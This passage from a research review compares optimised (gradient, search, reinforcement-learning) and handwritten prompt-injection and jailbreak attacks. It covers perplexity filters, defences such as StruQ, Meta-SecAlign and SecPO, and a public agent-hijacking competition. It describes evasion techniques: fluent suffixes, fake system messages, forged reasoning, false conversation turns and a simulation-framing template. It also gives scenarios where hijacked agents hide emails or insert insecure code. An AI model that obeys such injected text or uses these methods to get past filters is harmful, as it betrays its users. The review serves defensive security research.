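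Hofer and colleagues tested TAP, a method in which one language model writes and revises injections while another scores the results. They used 80 test cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, although only GCG used the model's gradients. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG's unstable search on a reasonable computing budget. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time.

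Repeated queries are easier to arrange because the attacker can make them all in advance. Labunets and colleagues needed 90 training requests for each string, but could send them from an ordinary developer account without involving a victim. The finished string may still get only one chance with each victim.

Exact placement matters less than it does for an ordinary suffix, as long as the attacker optimises over enough different contexts. Optimising over many tasks doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, and in Hofer and colleagues' tests, the resulting strings did at least as well as strings optimised for one task. The attacker must ensure that the model receives the intended tokens, since a page contains text and the application may split it into different ones. Hofer and colleagues converted each candidate to text and back to tokens, and rejected it if the tokens changed. They also allowed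 only ordinary printable characters, which are more likely to survive storage and processing.

Unreadable text is less of a problem for an attacker when no person reads it. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems on live web pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display. When the victim does see the string, as in Fu and colleagues' scenario, gibberish can even help the attacker by hiding the string's purpose. But software that measures perplexity can detect gibberish. TAP avoids this weakness by writing its injections in ordinary language, and it still beat GCG on Qwen3-4B.

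## Comparing attacks at equal fluency and equal computing cost

The most common objection to optimised strings is that they look like gibberish, so a simple filter should be able to stop them. A comparison that ignores fluency favours the optimiser, because it can use text that no handwritten attack would contain. Ignoring compute also favours it, since GCG may test hundreds of thousands of candidates while someone with a handwritten template sends a single message. A fairer comparison holds every attack to the same limits on fluency and compute.

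### Perplexity and the first filters

Filters for gibberish usually measure perplexity. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to w_n, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to guess among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose a request has four tokens, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 25%. Their product is 1/256, so the request's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. An attacker then appends four tokens that each have a probability of one in 10,000. The suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, which raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to 200. If the request had been 36 tokens long with the same perplexity, the suffix would have raised the total only to about 9. Some filters also check the text in short windows, because a short suffix may barely raise the perplexity of a long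 prompt.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used the small model GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts produced by GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are longer because they combine a full request with a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

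In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter stopped practically every GCG suffix on five open models, but it also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary requests when it scored the whole prompt and 9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high to justify rejecting flagged prompts outright, but suggested that a provider could pass them to a further check.

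### Making the strings readable

An attacker who expects a filter can include perplexity in the search. Jain and colleagues changed GCG's loss to

(1 − α) · token-forcing loss + α · perplexity loss

where α sets how much readability counts. At an α of 0.1, the strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the attack worked hardly better than sending the request alone. Shorter strings did somewhat better:

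| Tokens in the string, with α at 0.1 | Jailbreaks the model | Passes the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% |
| 20 | 32% | 17% |

An attack has to achieve both goals. If success at one were independent of success at the other, the ten-token strings would achieve both about 17% of the time. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers of 2023 could not satisfy both goals at once, and left open whether better optimisers could.

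Later methods produce much more natural strings. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 misses them. The fluency comes from a constraint on the search, and variants without it had perplexities of around 720 and 3,086. *GASP* (2024) trains a language model to write readable suffixes. These suffixes also had low perplexity under several other models, so the result didn't depend on a single scoring model.

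A trained generator makes new suffixes with very little computation, but each one may be unlikely to work. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes for three other models and tested it on Llama-2-13b-chat. It succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 suffixes per request, 73% with 25 and 5% with one. Repetition explains most of the increase, because 25 independent attempts with a 5% chance each would include a success 72% of the time. Generating 100 suffixes takes 0.041 seconds, but that excludes the work of collecting the training suffixes. The 5% rate matters more for a string planted in a document, which may get only one attempt.

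### One fluency limit for every attack

Perplexity depends on the model that computes it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that studies of attacks typically compute it with the target model, whereas studies of defences tend to use one separate model throughout. A perplexity of 200 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

Boreiko and colleagues, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace the language model with a table of counts from about a trillion tokens of text. Each token's probability depends only on the token before it:

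p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) = (times wᵢ follows wᵢ₋₁) / (times wᵢ₋₁ occurs)

If "river" occurs 100,000 times in the collection and "bank" follows it 2,000 times, "bank" gets a probability of 2%. If "seven" follows it once, "seven" gets 0.001%. Pairs that never occur need a small correction, since a probability of zero would make the perplexity infinite. The usual formula turns these probabilities into a score for the prompt. The score is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens made it high. The limit is set so that nearly all ordinary requests pass.

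Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to work within the limit, because filtering finished attacks would be unfair to methods that weren't designed to meet it. A token search such as GCG can discard swaps that would break the limit before it chooses the best one. When a language model writes the attack, the attacker can reject a draft that breaks the limit and ask for another. Boreiko and colleagues measure computation as the total number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a neural network, which puts methods that compute gradients on the same scale as methods that use a second model to write prompts.

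Under these limits, methods that search over tokens clearly outperformed the newer ones that use a language model to write the attack. All the attacks succeeded less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. The token-search methods' lead therefore doesn't depend on complete gibberish, although gibberish had made them look stronger. The most effective attacks still relied on unusual pairs of tokens. Some pairs were absent from the collection, and others were typical of particular sources, such as code or Reddit. A stricter limit might weaken the token-search methods further, but it would also reject more ordinary requests.

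Counting pairs is a crude test of readability. A phrase like "the end of the day of the week of the" contains only common pairs but means nothing. An attack that passes this test may still look strange to a person, so these results are better evidence about automatic filters than about human readers.

### What perplexity misses

Fluency also has little to do with whether a text is harmful or true. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while the misspelling "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore block the misspelled sentence and allow the one with the reversed meaning.

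Perplexity also works poorly for detecting planted documents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested false passages meant to mislead systems that answer questions from a collection of texts, with GPT-4 writing the misleading part of each passage. Any perplexity threshold that caught most of these passages also caught a large share of the clean text.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against an attack written in ordinary language. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. A coding assistant often processes such material, so a threshold that suits a general chatbot could be useless there. A filter that relies on counts from mostly English text would create a similar problem for people who write in other languages.

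An attacker can lower the perplexity of an unreadable string by repeating it. Language models assign higher probability to text that has already appeared, so the second copy of a strange passage has much lower perplexity than the first. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* describes a test in which repeating the planted text brought its perplexity down to 14.4, below the average for clean documents. A filter that checks perplexity one window at a time might still catch the first copy.

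### Attacks on one scale of computing

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks at an equal amount of computation but not at equal fluency. They count about 2NL operations each time a model with N parameters processes L tokens. Their total includes the operations of any second model that writes the attack and of the judge that scores the replies. One step of their version of GCG tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, and they count the whole step as processing the prompt 131 times.

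The comparison covers GCG and two alternatives that are readable or easy to write. In PAIR, a language model rewrites the request after each failure. The third attack picks at random from eight existing templates, such as role-play or an encoded version of the request. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. The percentages are the success rates after ten steps.

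| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, fully trained | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached half (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

GCG needed the most compute on every model, but its search had barely started. It ran ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard run. The templates, meanwhile, came from earlier human trial and error, which this measure of compute doesn't count. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict Boreiko and colleagues' ranking. Neither ranking holds for every compute budget, because a small budget favours attacks that somebody has already worked out, while a larger one gives an optimiser time to find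 something new.

GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5B version. Most of that increase comes from running a larger model, since the 7B version has about 15 times as many parameters. The success rate after ten steps shows that the larger model also resisted GCG better, but this accounts for less of the increase.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL has had extra safety training on attacks written in natural language. This training made PAIR less successful but raised GCG's success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only readable attacks would have seen an improvement in safety and missed the increase in GCG's success.

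Ehghaghi and colleagues also computed suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sent them to Qwen3-8B. This took little computing, but the success rate stopped rising at 15%, even with more computing on the small model. For an attacker who depends on transfer, the choice of model may matter more than the amount of computing.

### Budgets for injected text

Injected instructions are harder to compare fairly because they differ in what writes them and how long the search takes. Hofer and colleagues found that injections written by a model, using a method called TAP, beat GCG on Qwen3-4B, and they timed both methods. A run against one known task took about 0.6 hours for TAP and 1.5 for GCG. When the injection had to work across 18 training cases, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9.

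On those figures, TAP succeeds more often and runs faster. But GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections, and run time doesn't measure the computing that a model of that size needs. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the success rate of the injections meant for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below GCG's 24.1%. The ranking therefore depended on access to a strong model. A fluency limit would also have lowered only GCG's success rate.

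*Divide and Inject* (2026) studies injections that reach an agent in fragments. It compares its own method, AdaLCPI, with one modelled on an earlier attack called Trojan Hippo, and allows each the same number of candidates. With all the candidates allowed, AdaLCPI succeeded 61.4% of the time on average and the other attack 32.8%. On GPT-4.1, however, the other attack was ahead early in the search, so a study that allowed fewer candidates could have ranked the two in the opposite order on that model. Equal numbers of candidates also don't guarantee equal computing, since a long candidate takes more computing to process than a short one.

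Other benchmarks include optimised strings but optimise them only weakly. *INFUSE* (2026) adds GCG suffixes to plain injected instructions in one condition. The search runs for 200 steps with 32 candidates per step, or 6,400 in total, a fortieth of a standard run. It also uses a single model, Llama-3-8B, and one fixed affirmative sentence as the target. If these suffixes add little on other models, the result reflects this set-up more than optimised injections in general.

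The handwritten attack in a comparison can be just as weak. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a plain injected instruction worked on Llama-3.1-8B in 21% of cases when the task was to summarise email. Presenting the instruction as coming from an authority raised this to 70% without an optimiser. An optimised string that succeeded half the time would therefore beat the plain instruction but not the one attributed to an authority. On some of the benchmark's reviewing tasks, plain instructions already succeeded every time, so an optimiser could not raise the success rate.

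### Whether real attackers compute gradients

All these budgets assume that an attacker would use that much computation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the attacks researchers study. The paper was written shortly after the release of ChatGPT and covers machine learning in general, including spam and phishing filters.

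In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues described searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

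Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Counting queries or operations leaves out the time people spend, which the researchers want threat models to include. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed, only three gave a cost in money.

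Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. They conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients. A victim who finds a strange string may have no way to tell how the attacker produced it, and attackers don't usually publish their methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

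Defenders of worst-case testing reply that past incidents are a poor guide to what a defence can withstand. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must resist future attacks as well as existing ones. The researchers broke seven of nine recently accepted defences for image classifiers, several of which had worked mainly by making gradients hard to use. Weak attacks can also make text models look more robust than they are. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), researchers built test cases known to have a successful adversarial input, and the best attacks of the time failed to find it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a defence that seemed to help much more against a small search than against a larger one.

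Another reply is that attackers who never compute a gradient could still use optimised strings, because they can run much the same search without one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, as GCG does after drawing up its shortlist. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random choices on two groups of agent tasks, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) presents a suffix search that needs neither gradients nor a handwritten template, though it still needs the model's output scores.

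The two sides are partly answering different questions. A developer who wants to know whether a defence works should test it against the strongest attack available. One who is deciding which problem to fix first should consider what attackers are likely to do, and handwritten tricks, which need little computing, are among the most likely attacks. The likely choice of attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Jain and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, which makes a computed jailbreak unnecessary. Retraining a private copy doesn't help someone hijack another person's assistant, because the victim's model stays unchanged. Optimisation against an open model therefore makes more practical sense for planted text than for jailbreaks.

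*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counts 37 papers on injection attacks, of which 14 use optimisation, six with gradients and eight without. But it finds that defences and benchmarks still mainly use handwritten templates to measure security.

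## The same defences attacked by gradients, search and people

Most studies of optimised and handwritten attacks use different models, goals and budgets, so their success rates are hard to compare. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, two prompt-injection defences by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, allow a more direct comparison because researchers have attacked each with handwritten text, GCG and language models that write injections.

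### Teaching a model to ignore a marked section

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) borrows the solution to SQL injection, which is to pass commands and data separately. The system takes a prompt, which the model should obey, and data, which it should only process. The model still reads both as one stream of tokens, so software marks the start of each section with reserved tokens and deletes those markers from any data that contains them. The model learns what the markers mean from training examples, about half of which are ordinary. Most of the others have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake reply like the ones in false conversation histories. The correct answer always ignores this instruction.

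Meta-SecAlign also marks the data section, but it trains the model on pairs of answers. For each input x that contains an injection, the original model writes a good answer, which responds to the user's request as if the injection were absent, and a bad answer, which responds only to the injection. Training then minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( p(good | x) / p₀(good | x) ) − log( p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x) ) ] )

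where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the new model favours the good answer more strongly than the original did.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning raised this to 84.5%. The model trained with every injection at the end also had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, so a low rate isn't evidence of a useful defence unless the agent can still complete its tasks.

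### Handwritten injections against GCG

The StruQ paper tests both kinds of attack on the same 208 everyday requests. Each attack adds a final instruction to the data, telling the model to print a particular word. The comparison also includes TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the injection.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
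| Plain instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| False reply in the model's own markup | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG suffix | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

GCG had almost no advantage over the best handwritten attack on the unprotected models. Against models trained with StruQ to resist such attacks, the handwritten attack never succeeded, while GCG still succeeded more than half the time.

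Meta-SecAlign shows the same pattern on the same requests. Chen and colleagues reported a 0.5% success rate for handwritten injections against the defended 70B model, even when a success meant that any of six attacks worked. With GCG suffixes, the rate was 47.1%, down from 98.1% without the defence. The defended 8B model resisted GCG better, at 20.7%.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack, but far more effort went into the optimised ones. GCG had the model's weights and tested up to 256,000 candidates for each request. The handwritten attacks used stock phrases that ignored the user's request. Chen and colleagues think this is why the optimised attacks did better on StruQ. Of the injections that TAP wrote against the defended models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the user's request. A person could also tailor an injection to each request, so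 the table is better evidence about stock phrases than about what people can do.

The StruQ paper includes one handwritten attack tailored to its defence. The attack uses false replies whose markers differ slightly from the real ones, such as by a changed letter or a missing colon, to get past the filter that deletes markers. The best variant succeeded 96% of the time on the unprotected models and 1% on the defended ones.

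### Four kinds of attacker

Fixed attacks are prepared in advance and are the same for every defence, while adaptive attacks change according to how the defence responds. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers were testing defences almost entirely with fixed attacks, or with optimisers that used little compute and were not adjusted to the defence. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection.

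All of their attacks follow the same loop, which is to propose some candidates, score them, keep the best and use those to propose more. They differ mainly in who or what makes the proposals:

- **Gradients:** GCG chooses which tokens to swap.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A language model writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
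- **Search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, for up to 800 attempts. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10.
- **People:** More than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes wrote injections by hand and watched how the agent responded.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The four detectors that screen text for injections did little better. Search attacks evaded three of them at least 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

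AgentDojo's fixed attack reportedly succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while search succeeded 96% of the time. The median successful search took 37 attempts, compared with 14 on the same Llama model without the defence. The training therefore more than doubled the median number of attempts but hardly changed how often search succeeded.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Like GCG's loss, its score essentially measured how likely the model was to produce the target word. But GCG swapped tokens, while the reinforcement-learning attack wrote readable text, often posing as a system message. GCG's 58% success rate on StruQ evidently reflected the limits of GCG as well as the strength of the defence. The reinforcement-learning attack didn't need gradients, but its scoring required the model's output probabilities,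 which many commercial services don't reveal.

MELON, another of the 12 defences, gives some idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the documents. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction for that action probably came from a document. A search without any information about this method succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model. With the details, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding injections that took effect only in the first run.

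### How far the comparison goes

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" because the number of possible prompts is huge and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. They recommend the other three methods. They also describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and hard to tune.

However, they ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences, a system prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against it, and reinforcement learning 98%. Their experiments therefore contain no case in which a gradient attack failed and another method worked. For each defence they chose the attacks they expected to do best, and they mostly used the tests from the original papers. They warn that the figures can't be compared across defences. Nor can the figures be used to rank the four kinds of attacker.

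The 12 defences also leave out an important group of systems, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add new actions. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because their attacks were bound to fail on most of the selected tasks. They note that such systems can handle fewer kinds of task.

People and search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded on every one. But up to several hundred people worked on each combination, and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. These results support the claim that a large crowd beats one run of the search, but they don't establish that a typical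 skilled person does.

Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, the agent used GPT-5 mini and a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Between 0.2% and 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much the model reasoned. At 0.2%, 1,000 independent submissions would have an 86% chance of at least one success. The success rate also depends on who is submitting. In another challenge, 29% of submissions worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 44% with one, which probably reflects differences between the participants more than the effect of the defence.

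### Better suffixes on the same model

Meta-SecAlign-70B had resisted just over half of GCG's attacks, but within months Panfilov and colleagues tested agent-written optimisers, the best of which broke it every time. The two studies used different computing budgets, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but much of the model's apparent resistance to gradient attacks came from the weakness of GCG.

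This result and the 96% for search concern the same defended model but different threats. The suffixes required the model's weights and produced one harmless word, while the search needed no gradients and made an agent take actions such as sending an email. The search result is more relevant to an outsider's attack on a commercial agent. The suffix result is more useful for judging whether the training removed the weakness or only hid it from familiar attacks. Neither study ran both methods with the same goal, access and computing budget, so it is unclear which would be more effective.

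Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least withstand optimisers developed by AI agents, because the agents automate adapting an attack. That is a reasonable minimum, but defences would still need to be tested against attacks written in readable text.

### Training on stronger attacks

In a 2026 revision of their Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the results of the search attacks, state that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", and conclude that prompt injection is not solved.

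Nasr and colleagues had pointed to a possible remedy from research on images, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed and only training against attacks optimised during the training itself gave meaningful robustness. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, apply this idea to prompt injection. For each training example, a language model makes up to 240 attempts to break the current version of the defended model, and the training uses the best one. (Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, also worked on StruQ and SecPO.)

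SecPO also corrects a flaw in Meta-SecAlign's loss, which compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the injected input. The original model often follows the injection, so this behaviour is a poor reference. SecPO instead uses the original model's behaviour on the same input without the injection, replacing p₀(· | x) with p₀(· | clean x).

Suppose the original model favours the bad answer by 40 units of log-probability when it reads the injection, and the good answer by 60 when the injection is absent. (These numbers are invented.) Partway through training, the new model favours neither. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ is

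- old loss: 0.1 × (0 + 40) = 4
- new loss: 0.1 × (0 − 60) = −6

The further this number is above zero, the less the example affects the next update. The old loss gives the example about 2% of the maximum weight, because the model has already improved so much on a bad standard. The new loss gives it more than 99%, so training keeps pushing the model towards the good answer.

The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B, which Chen and colleagues trained on injections optimised against a smaller Llama model. SEP is a collection of ordinary tasks, each with its own injected instruction. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack one model.

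| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, search with 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, TAP with 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith with 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, search with 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look almost equally good against fixed attacks. Against search attacks on AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign is barely better than no defence, while SecPO stops most attacks with no noticeable drop in performance on ordinary tasks. In the SEP search test, SecPO's stronger training attacks alone lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and its new loss function lowered it to 13.3%.

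The AgentDojo search covers only 80 cases, so the 8.8% success rate represents seven successes. In the same test, search succeeded in 11.3% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 90% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both are commercial models released in the same year.

Passing one adaptive test doesn't guarantee passing another. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model with feedback on every token instead of on whole answers. The defended model writes a reply to an injected input, and the original model, which sees the input without the injection, scores each token of that reply. A reply that does the user's task and then obeys the injection can therefore earn credit for the first part and a penalty for the second. PISmith succeeded against the defended model in only 9.0% of cases, but the SecPO team's 800-attempt search succeeded in 86.7%. PISmith had only ten attempts per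 case, which may explain part of the gap. Retraining the model on SecPO's stronger injections cut the search's success rate to 34.4%.

Chen and colleagues leave gradient attacks out of their main threat model because they assume that attackers lack the model's weights and that a perplexity filter would catch unreadable strings. But they have published the weights of their defended models, so anyone attacking an application built on one of them could compute the gradients. The more fluent suffixes would also get past the filter. The paper reports better resistance to GCG, but Meta-SecAlign's history shows how much a GCG test can understate the risk from newer optimisers.

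The attacks that still beat SecPO mostly present the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked a coding agent to repair a software environment, and the attacker had written in a project file that the tests would pass only if the agent also added an insecure piece of code. The agent repaired the environment and added the code. On another collection of agent tasks, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, which would make those attacks harder to notice. Chen and colleagues expect future attackers to rely more on misleading information, such as a false bug report that leads the agent to install a malicious package. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data may not prevent such attacks, because a false report needn't contain instructions.

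## Hand-written injections against working agents

The injections that still get past specially trained models are mostly readable text, which people can write without an optimiser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition held by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The competition mainly tested the models themselves, whereas the earlier human contest tested defences. Several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes helped to organise it. Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models were among the most resistant, but participants saw the models only under random names.

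### A harmful action and an innocent reply

The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare in 18, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the participant could write one piece of outside content that the agent would read, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement.

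In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes a marketing email in the inbox. This email has to make the assistant mark a different email, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

An attack had to meet two conditions. The agent had to take the harmful action, and its final reply had to give no sign of it, because users tend to read only that reply and not the long log of actions behind it. A program checked the action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. (Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks.)

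The success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because a successful attack must also pass the check on the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those passed the check, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%. About 24% of its harmful actions passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who learns from the reply that the agent has sent money to a stranger may still be unable to get it back.

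Across all models, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. These rates count every attempt, although participants submitted only a quarter of them for judging. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so most of the unsubmitted attempts were probably obvious failures.

### Why a rate of 0.5% still matters

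If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 would have a 92% chance. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

However, the attempts weren't really independent, because some scenarios were much harder than others. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A separate Gray Swan test better shows how repeated attempts raise the success rate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent,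 the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The 0.5% is also an average over thousands of drafts, and an attacker needs only one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had broken, at least half worked again. Someone could therefore make a few hundred attempts on their own account, keep the email that worked, and send it to thousands of people. That email's success rate matters more to the recipients than the average across drafts. It would probably be lower than in the re-runs, because they used exactly the same scenario and every recipient's inbox is different.

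### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 2.5% on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model. They also include re-runs on the model that each attack had originally broken.

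Attacks transferred much better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Ball and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry with GCG suffixes.

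Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But participants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and if these were the easy ones, the same attacks would do well on other models partly because the scenarios were easy. Either way, a person writing injections by hand has good reason to practise on the most resistant model available. An attacker who needs gradients usually has to work with an open model, which may be much easier to break than the target.

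Some of the handwritten attacks were nearly universal. The most successful template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with changes to only a sentence or a few words. Forged reasoning and false user and assistant messages were also common. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate in the competition (4.3% of attempts), but this result may not apply to models that reason before they act, because the organisers had turned reasoning off for most of the models. False user and assistant messages succeeded about 30% of the time in the re-runs.

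One participant wrote all 63 of the successful attacks that used the simulation template. The organisers removed exact duplicates but not near copies, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer distinct ideas. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

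### Capability and resistance

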